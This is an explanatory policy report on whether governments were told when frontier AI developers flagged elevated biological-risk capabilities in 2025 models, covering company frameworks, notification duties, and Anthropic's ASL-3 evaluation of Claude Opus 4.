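# Whether governments were informed when frontier AI models reached elevated biological risk levels in 2025

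## What happened in 2025, and what it means for a government to be informed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Before release, their developers test them for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Between May and August 2025, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each announced that a new model had come close enough to a dangerous level of biological capability to need more than the ordinary protections.

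The companies made these judgements themselves, so the US and British governments could learn of them only if a company told them, let officials test the model, or published its findings. It is much easier to establish what the companies concluded than how much the two governments knew and whether they knew it before the public did.

The findings appear in four documents that the companies published with the models: Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card or model card is a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards.)

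| Release | Model | The company's label | What the company left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, as a precaution | Whether the model needs them |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | "High capability" in the biological and chemical domain, as a precaution | Whether the model meets the definition of High; no "definitive evidence" |
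| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Early-warning alert threshold for "CBRN Uplift Level 1" | Whether the model has reached the level itself |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, specifically its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking (OpenAI) | "High capability" in the biological and chemical domain, as a precaution | Whether the model meets the definition of High; "on the cusp" |

Calling all four findings "biological" is a slight simplification. OpenAI's category includes chemistry, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind use the wider category CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters targeted only biological weapons, though. Google DeepMind referred only to "certain CBRN scenarios" and did not disclose the details.

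### Frameworks, thresholds and uplift

Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, in which it lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to stronger protections if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. All three depend on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the baseline protections are no longer enough and the company has to add more. Anthropic's added protections, called ASL-3, combine filters that make the model harder to misuse with security that makes its weights (the numbers a trained model consists of) harder to steal.

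The companies set similar but not identical thresholds. Anthropic's applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education get, make or use CBRN weapons. OpenAI reserves High for a model that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The relevant one, CBRN Uplift Level 1, applies to models that could substantially increase the ability of an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the CCL, so that it gets a warning while a model may still be short of that level.

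All of these definitions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. A model that recites a widely known fact provides almost no uplift. Anthropic says, for example, that its ASL-3 measures are not meant to stop people from learning the chemical formula for sarin. Uplift includes only help that a person could not easily have found elsewhere, so measuring it requires a comparison. OpenAI ran a modest one for ChatGPT agent, in which contractors trained in sciences other than biology answered questions about producing abrin or anthrax, once with search engines and once with the model. Google DeepMind asked experts to estimate how much more likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time the attacker would save.

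Neither method closely replicates a real attempt to make a biological weapon, because nobody can run one as a test. There was no agreed method in 2025, and there still isn't. NIST, the US standards agency, has draft guidance on evaluating uplift open for public comment until February 2027. So in 2025 each company used its own test and set its own threshold, and a government that heard "the model has reached the threshold" would have needed to ask whose threshold it was and which test the company had used.

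Biology came first partly because of how severe the threat could be. OpenAI regards biological threats as potentially worse than chemical ones, so it concentrates its testing on biology and applies the results to the whole category. Unlike a nerve agent, a pathogen can copy itself and spread from person to person.

Biological warnings also tended to come first because language models are good at patiently troubleshooting for someone who is stuck. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic said that developing the weapons it worries about takes a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often stalls at one or more bottlenecks. An attacker would have to return to the model for help many times over a long period. At OpenAI, other dangerous abilities lagged behind. The company found that ChatGPT agent was roughly as capable at hacking as its predecessor, o3, and below the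 High level. Google DeepMind was an exception, because its earlier model Gemini 2.5 Pro had already set off the alert for help with cyberattacks.

### What the companies did not conclude

None of the companies said it had shown its model to be dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tried before. But Anthropic was still evaluating the model and kept open the option of returning to ASL-2, its baseline. It had also decided, after launching Sonnet 3.7, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. The activation of ASL-3 is weaker evidence about Opus 4 than it first appears, because it partly reflects a plan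 made before Anthropic had reached a conclusion about the model.

OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" for either of its models, but its reasons for applying the High label differed. Its previous models were already near the threshold and ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable, so OpenAI worried that a series of small improvements could carry a model across without any single one looking alarming. The case for gpt-5-thinking was thinner. OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it applied the High label mainly to prepare for later, stronger versions. Google DeepMind claimed the least. It had an alert, wanted further study, and put extra safeguards in place in the meantime.

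The difference between confirming that a model has reached a threshold and being unable to rule it out matters for notification, because a promise or law about notification has a trigger. If the trigger is that a model *reaches* a threshold, a company that says only that it cannot rule this out may argue that it has nothing to report yet. Another company with the same evidence may interpret the trigger more broadly and notify the government. An official also learns something different from "we cannot rule it out" than from "we have confirmed it". The difference probably matters little to people using the models, since all three companies added safeguards anyway.

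### The two institutes

Two government bodies were the most likely to hear of such findings early. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025 (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025), twelve days after the release of Claude Opus 4, so it had its old name at the first release in the table and its new one at the other three. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks" (Lutnick's statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025), including biosecurity. In 2026 it changed its name again, to the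 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and intended to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers secure their systems.

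Neither institute licensed models or could forbid a release in 2025. They tested what companies agreed to let them test. CAISI was still adding agreements in 2026, when CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Four ways of finding out

When a company says it "worked with government" on a model, it could mean that it gave formal notice of its conclusion, shared its results, or granted access for testing. Even if it did none of these, officials could still read the public announcement.

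Formal notice is a message telling a government body that a model has reached a capability threshold, or that the company is treating it as though it had. This is the best evidence available because it gives an official the conclusion itself on a particular date. However, a one-line notice that a model now counts as High gives the recipient no way to check the judgement, and the recipient may file it and do nothing. A promise to notify is not enough to show that notice took place. That requires the message, or a statement from the sender or the recipient that it was sent.

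When a company shares its own test results with a government body, officials have evidence, but it is less certain that they know the company's conclusion, because the same results can support different risk classifications. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, outscored four in five PhD-level experts on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, and had no large effect on the contractors' answers about abrin and anthrax. Someone who saw only those figures could reasonably have placed the model above or below the threshold for High capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommended classifying it as High.

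Testing access means that a government body used the model or its safeguards for its own tests. The testers then know the system at first hand and may form a view of the danger before the company has settled on one. But they may never hear what the company concluded, and what the company asked them to test matters a great deal. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI let CAISI and UK AISI attack prototypes of its biological safeguards, using queries that OpenAI supplied, and the first rounds ran on the older model o3. These attacks tested whether the safeguards held. To find out what the model could do for an attacker who got past them, OpenAI turned to specialists such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside government, whose staff had a version without the usual refusals. Officials who test biological safeguards will presumably guess that the company is worried about biology,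 and they may well be right, but it would be a stretch to say that the company has told them so.

Public announcement is the easiest of the four to prove, but it is the least informative about private dealings. Any official can read a system card from the day it is published, so governments had access to the finding by that date at the latest, whether or not anyone in government read it. A public announcement may also contain less than a private briefing. To avoid helping attackers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind withheld the attack scenarios they had studied. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on its safeguards, leaving out the sensitive parts.

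For each of these channels, it matters who in government knew. CAISI is a technical office within a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. What its testers knew in July 2025 may have reached the Commerce Secretary, the White House and the intelligence agencies, or it may have stayed with the testers. A year later the administration was trying to give CAISI a more direct line to the White House, which suggests that the earlier route was indirect. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to White House officials, and according to ABC News, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Senior officials may also learn things that the testers don't. A chief executive who phones a minister has informed the government, but CAISI's scientists may not hear about the call.

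Conversations of that kind do not appear in system cards, so the lack of a public record is poor evidence that nobody was told. The published record is also sometimes too vague to use. Google DeepMind described its outside testers as "specialist independent groups" without naming any, so a reader cannot tell whether they included a government institute.

The last thing to establish is when the government was told. An official who learns of a finding before release can ask the company to wait or to strengthen its safeguards, and can warn the agencies that would have to respond to an attack. A warning after release is still useful, but the model is already in use by then. The date the model was finished also matters, because a finished model sits on the company's computers for some time before release, and a thief could steal it from there. A message that arrives on the morning of a launch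 is technically notice before release, but it gives the official only a few hours to act.

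## What the companies had promised and what the law required in mid-2025

In mid-2025 neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring developers to report that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The US had something close to such a law until that January. Reporting was now voluntary, and the companies had made different commitments. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government. Google DeepMind had said it would aim to share information, subject to several conditions. OpenAI's framework contained no commitment to notify any government. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, the day after the release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and five days before GPT-5.

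### The three frameworks side by side

All three companies revised their frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind's version 2.0 dates from 4 February, OpenAI's version 2 from 15 April and Anthropic's version 2.2 from 14 May, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. These versions stayed in force through all four releases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still listed the Anthropic and OpenAI versions as current in December. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 in September, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a later commentary.

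| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | "will notify" | "aim to share information" | No promise to notify a government; "will release information" publicly |
| Trigger | A model requires more than ASL-2 | A model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" | A major deployment |
| Recipient | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "appropriate government authorities" | The public |
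| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Content | Unspecified | May include model details, test results and mitigation plans | Tests, results, reasons for deploying, and safeguards if the model is above High |

In section 7.2.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" whenever a model "requires stronger protections" than ASL-2. This is the firmest commitment in the three frameworks, because it has no qualifier such as "aim to" or "where appropriate" and does not depend on how much risk would remain once the safeguards were running.

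It also did not specify which agency to notify or what the message had to contain. A message to CAISI would count, and presumably so would one to the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security. A note reading "our new model requires ASL-3" would be enough, even though a model can need more than ASL-2 because of its skill at AI research and the note would not show whether weapons were the reason.

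Anthropic also set no deadline for notifying the government, although it was specific about timing elsewhere in the policy. It promised to share each decision to deploy, and the reports behind it, with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an external body that it consults on policy changes) before moving forward. It made no such promise to the government, so Anthropic could arguably have kept its word by sending a notice a week after the launch.

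The meaning of "requires" is less clear. Under section 3.3, Anthropic has to show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it can't, it will act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and move to ASL-3. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this may happen for a substantial period with models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold. On this reading, a model requires ASL-3 as soon as Anthropic fails to show that it is far enough below the threshold, and the promise to notify covers models that may have reached the threshold as well as those that have.

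On a narrower reading, a model requires ASL-3 only once Anthropic has determined that it does, and Anthropic has not yet made that determination if it turns on the safeguards while its assessment is still running. The broader reading fits the policy better, because section 3.3 provides for only two outcomes and a failed showing always leads to the second. But where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive decides what it means.

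When Anthropic releases a model publicly, it publishes summaries of its reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. For models that it keeps for further training or limited use, the company "currently" expected that it would "likely" share evaluation details with a US government entity instead (footnote 18).

Footnote 20 is the only passage in the policy under which information might have reached British officials. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treats the list as sensitive but planned to share it with "AI Safety Institutes", in the plural, and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An institute with the list would know which capabilities Anthropic was looking for, but would not know from it whether Anthropic had found them.

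Google DeepMind made a weaker commitment. The "Disclosure" section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company would "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities" if it judged that a model had reached a critical capability level (CCL) and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, repeats the commitment.

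Suppose a model sets off the alert for CBRN Uplift Level 1. Google DeepMind does not yet have to notify anyone, because an alert means only that the model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests. The framework requires the company to assess how close the model is to the CCL, consult experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan for its own governance councils to approve, but it gives governments no role in these steps.

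Even if further study shows that the model has reached the CCL, the clause may not apply, because it also requires the risk to be unmitigated, and the company's next step is to mitigate it. General release can go ahead only after a governance body has approved a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Google DeepMind would therefore consider the risk mitigated for any model it put on general release in line with its own framework.

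That leaves models that have reached a CCL and are still inside the company without adequate safeguards, and models whose safeguards fail after release. These may well be the cases in which a government would most want to hear from Google DeepMind, but a government that wanted to know whenever a model reached a CCL could not rely on this clause. Even in these cases, the company itself judges whether the risk is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help. It also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

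Google DeepMind's clause is better than Anthropic's in two respects. It is not limited to the American government, which matters because the company is based in London. It also describes what officials might receive, including the design and results of the tests and the company's plans for reducing the risk, though subject to confidentiality and commercial considerations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not require the company to tell a government when a model reaches High capability, or even Critical, the level above it. Under the framework, OpenAI takes feedback from "the U.S. government and its partners", where appropriate, when it decides which kinds of risk to track. It also promises to consult US government actors about models that could help with nuclear or radiological weapons, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. It makes no equivalent promise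 for biology, even though biology is one of the areas it tracks most closely.

For major deployments, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model was above the High threshold, OpenAI would also describe the safeguards, with redactions where necessary. It also said it would have third parties test a model's capabilities or safeguards if it judged that the deployment warranted this and suitable testers were available. A government institute could be one of those third parties, but OpenAI did not commit to choosing one.

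Publication tied to deployment gives officials no time to act beforehand, so it can replace separate notification only if they just need to find out eventually. OpenAI might also never publish findings on a High model that it kept for its own staff. Anthropic's footnote 18 addresses that situation, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent.

OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Version 2 omits this line, and its change log does not mention the removal. The removal may matter less than it seems, because the line covered access for testing rather than notifying the government of a conclusion about risk, and by 2025 OpenAI had a separate agreement with the US government about access.

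### Agreements and pledges outside the frameworks

That agreement dates from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into evaluating capabilities and reducing risks. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

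NIST's announcement summarises the memoranda without reproducing them, and does not specify how long before release a company has to provide access, what makes a model "major", or whether the company has to hand over its own conclusions. The memoranda may contain a clause on notification, but nothing in NIST's description suggests one. They are good evidence that each company had a channel to the institute, but they reveal little about what information passed through it. Google DeepMind was not a party to them and only reached its own agreement with CAISI in 2026.

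Less is known about the British arrangements, because the detailed terms on which developers let UK AISI test unreleased models do not appear to be public. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. The government later signed public memoranda with Anthropic, in February 2025, and with OpenAI, four days after the launch of ChatGPT agent. Both are broad statements of intent that also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services.

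The two institutes could also have shared information with each other. In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed to work together on tests for advanced models, largely by sharing what their institutes developed, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. NIST said that its institute would give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements in close collaboration with its British partner. Neither arrangement, as described, guaranteed that a finding disclosed to one institute would reach the other.

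All three companies also joined a broader pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed it there, and METR counted four more that joined later. Under Commitment VII, as given in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies pledge to be open about how they carry out the other commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They "should still share" details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments.

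This commitment comes closer to a shared promise to inform governments than anything in the frameworks. It fits these findings fairly well, because the attack scenarios that Anthropic and Google DeepMind withheld are the sort of detail a company cannot publish. But the drafters used "should" here, which is weaker than the "will" they used for public transparency, and they qualified the sharing with "as appropriate". They set no deadline and did not tie the sharing to any particular result. A company could meet the commitment by briefing officials once a year on how its framework works.

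The term "home government" also leaves Britain's role unclear. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home government is plainly the American one. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so either government could qualify. When the UK government announced the commitments, it said companies would take input from home governments, again "as appropriate", in setting their thresholds. Google DeepMind thanked the UK institute for its input on the February 2025 framework, so British officials had at least some part in shaping the rules the company later used to judge Deep Think.

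The earlier commitments that all three companies made to the White House in July 2023 included working towards sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that its policy helped satisfy both those commitments and the Seoul ones. Neither set gave governments the power to compel a company to report.

### The American reporting duty and its revocation

The US did have such a power for a little over a year. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety information with the federal government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023). That 1950 law gives presidents wide authority over private industry for national defence.

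Section 4.2 of the order required developers of what it called dual-use foundation models to report, on an ongoing basis, their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests (tests in which people try to draw out harmful behaviour). The results were to follow NIST guidance. Until that existed, companies had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Much of the testing behind the four announcements of 2025 was of this kind.

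A company had to hand over its test scores and describe its safeguards, but it did not have to say that it was treating a model as "High", so the government would probably have received the companies' results but not necessarily their conclusions. It is also uncertain which of the four models the order would have covered. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the companies have not published how many operations they used to train these models. The department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never made it final.

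The order also gave the government a process for considering biological findings. It instructed the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult AI companies and outside model evaluators and evaluate how people could misuse AI to produce CBRN weapons (Federal Register, 2023). The secretary then had to report to the president on which types of model posed such risks and recommend how to oversee them.

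President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through item (ggg) of *Executive Order 14148* (2025). A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, instructed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the Biden order. Congress had passed no statute to replace it. The reporting duty had ended four months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

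No state had filled the gap either, since California did not enact its law on frontier models until September 2025. A 2026 federal order took up some of the same tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary.

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had introduced no bill by August 2025. A company that did not tell UK AISI about a biological finding would have broken no British law on AI.

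### The EU's duties from 2 August 2025

The EU was the exception. Its AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which applied from 2 August 2025 under Article 113. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

Article 52 requires the developer of such a model to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The amount of computation used in training usually triggers this legal duty, so a company can comply in full by telling the Commission that it has trained a very large model, without mentioning biology. Under Article 55, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents,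 though a worrying test result does not in itself count as an incident.

A biological finding is more likely to reach the Commission through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories have to assess four specified risks, including CBRN. Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, requires them to define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They record the assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, along with their reasons for releasing the model and the safeguards they have applied.

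The developer must give this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the EU market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Unlike anything in the three frameworks, this duty has a named recipient, a deadline and a list of contents. The AI Office still gets little warning, because the developer can deliver the report on launch day.

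Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could do little in the first year to a company that fell short, because its enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, did not begin until 2 August 2026. It had also said that during that year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment immediately.

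Article 111 of the Act gives developers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Going by their release dates, three of the four models qualify for this extension. Claude Opus 4 came out ten weeks before the cutoff, ChatGPT agent 16 days before and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think one day before. Only GPT-5, released on 7 August, came under the new duties from the start.

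ChatGPT agent's classification is less certain than its release date suggests, because OpenAI launched it without access for users in the European Economic Area. If its underlying model first became available there after 2 August, it belongs with GPT-5. Deep Think could arguably be treated as an earlier release, because it belongs to the Gemini 2.5 family, which was already on the market.

For GPT-5, OpenAI owed the Commission a notification and, as a signatory, a model report covering the biological risk. The Act binds Commission officials to confidentiality and does not require them to share a developer's report with the British or American government.

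## Claude Opus 4: Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. Its tests could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, though Anthropic had not established that it could. The US and British institutes had both tested the model before its release, so some officials in each government had direct knowledge of it before the public did. It is much less clear whether Anthropic formally told the US government, as it had promised in its policy, that Opus 4 required stronger protections.

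### How Anthropic reached the decision

The fullest account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several versions of each model during training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Some versions did better on weapons questions and others on hacking, so to be cautious, the team compiled the scores from every version.

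These scores went into a capability report. A second internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which protections each model needed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the report. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results but did not name them, and it did not describe any government body as taking part in the decision.

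A low score on most of the tests made Anthropic confident that a model lacked the ability in question, but a high score did not prove that the model could help with a real attack. Proving that takes harder tests, usually trials with human participants, which are slow and complicated to run. A company can therefore know for some time that a model might be over the threshold without knowing whether it is. Anthropic was in this position with Opus 4. The same tests gave a clear enough answer for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-2.

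### The planning trial

The most informative test measured how much the models helped people plan. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools. The contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

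The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model group's average by the control group's. It reported an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4, presumably using unrounded averages, since 63 / 25 is 2.52. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 1.53 under the same rubric.

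Anthropic's threat analysis had found that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

The margin was thin. With the control group at 25%, the Opus 4 group would have reached the uplift limit of 2.8 by scoring 70% (2.8 × 25), seven points more than it did. The uplift would also have exceeded the limit if the Opus 4 group had still scored 63% but the control group had averaged just under 22.5% (63 / 2.8), about 2.5 points lower than it did.

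The groups were far too small to measure differences of that size. Anthropic reported each average with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If that margin is the spread among individual participants, then with about nine people in a group, each average is uncertain by roughly 13 / √9, or 4.3 points. That is 17% of the control group's score and 7% of the Opus 4 group's score, which combine to an uncertainty of about 19% in the ratio (the square root of 0.17² + 0.07²). The uplift is then about 2.5, give or take 0.5, a range that includes the limit of 2.8. If the 13 points are instead the uncertainty in each average, the range is about three times as wide.

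The upper limit, an uplift of 5, was also poorly suited to this trial. A perfect plan scores 100%, which is only four times the control group's 25%, so no model could have reached the limit. Anthropic listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative sign of significant risk but did not define it. If it means the difference between the groups' scores, no model could have reached that either, because the control group's score left room for a gain of at most 75 points. If it means the score of the group using the model, Opus 4 was 17 points short. On most readings, then, the trial could reassure Anthropic but could not show that the model had reached the upper limit.

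The result may have meant little for a real attack. Every participant made critical failures, and Anthropic considers written plans a weak substitute for carrying out an attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. But the participants had only two days. The policy's threshold assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year, who could presumably get more out of the model.

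Scoring slightly under the limit on one test didn't settle the matter, mainly because Anthropic had put the burden of proof on itself. Until October 2024 its policy relied on tests specified in advance. Since then the policy has required Anthropic to make the case that a model is far enough below the threshold, even if the model improves somewhat after testing through better prompting, further training or other widely available techniques.

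A government official who received only the figure of 2.53 and the limit of 2.8 could reasonably have concluded that the risk was acceptable, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 after seeing the same numbers.

### The virology tasks and the outside experts

Two further tests measured how well the model could work through a long task by itself, as an agent. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy. Each test covered acquiring a different pathogen and had a design part and a laboratory-protocol part. A score below 0.50 would rule out ASL-3, a score above 0.80 would count towards ruling it in, and a score in between would call for more testing. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task and 0.72 on the second.

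Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.1 that August, breaks the scores down by part. Opus 4 scored 0.98 for design and 0.85 for protocols on the first task, and 0.91 and 0.79 on the second. Multiplying the two parts gives almost exactly the overall scores (0.98 × 0.85 = 0.83 and 0.91 × 0.79 = 0.72), so the model was very good at design and lost most of its marks on the laboratory protocols.

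Taken alone, the 0.83 suggests that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote only that the model's performance on both tasks "increases our level of concern". Six months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 explained that a score above a rule-in limit does not automatically mean a model has crossed the threshold, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh all the evidence together.

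That evidence included the judgement of Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, who spent three days in extended conversations with the models. Anthropic set no pass mark, but asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding.

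| Test | Anthropic's limit | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | Up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
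| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching human level |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Complete success on at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

Overall, the results were mixed. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. The virology questions with images were no longer informative, since even Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts. Together, the results are fairly good support for Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out ASL-3, but much weaker support for a claim that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold.

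Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. The ASL-4 threshold concerns help for state weapons programmes. A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days with helpful-only versions of the model and found them about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7.

The pieces of evidence are also less independent of one another than they look. Deloitte graded the planning trial, helped develop the virology tasks, wrote the 33 questions and supplied the experts. Its staff may well have been right, but if they misunderstood what stops people from making these weapons, the mistake could have affected several results at once. That makes the two governments' separate testing more valuable.

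### What the two institutes saw before release

Anthropic wrote in section 7.5 of the system card that the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) and UK AISI had carried out "joint pre-deployment testing" of Opus 4. The institutes independently assessed catastrophic risks in three areas, including CBRN, the category that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. This passage is the best evidence that either government knew about the model's dangerous abilities before the public did.

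The institutes' work on Opus 4 also examined the danger more directly than their work on ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI described as testing whether safeguards would hold. With Opus 4, they could judge for themselves whether the model would be dangerous if misused.

Anthropic did not give the dates or length of the testing, or specify how much of the CBRN work concerned biology. It also did not report what the institutes found, so the system card does not show whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusion or were more or less worried.

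The evidence that Anthropic shared its own results is weaker. Anthropic wrote in the system card that the institutes "will also receive" a copy of the capabilities report with minimal redactions. The report would have been very informative, because it contained the findings and recommendations that the chief executive used to make the decision. But the future tense suggests that the institutes did not yet have it when Anthropic wrote the system card. The Frontier Red Team issued the final version only at the end of the assessment, so Anthropic had a fairly short time to send it before release. The institutes may have received it a few days before the launch, on the day, or afterwards.

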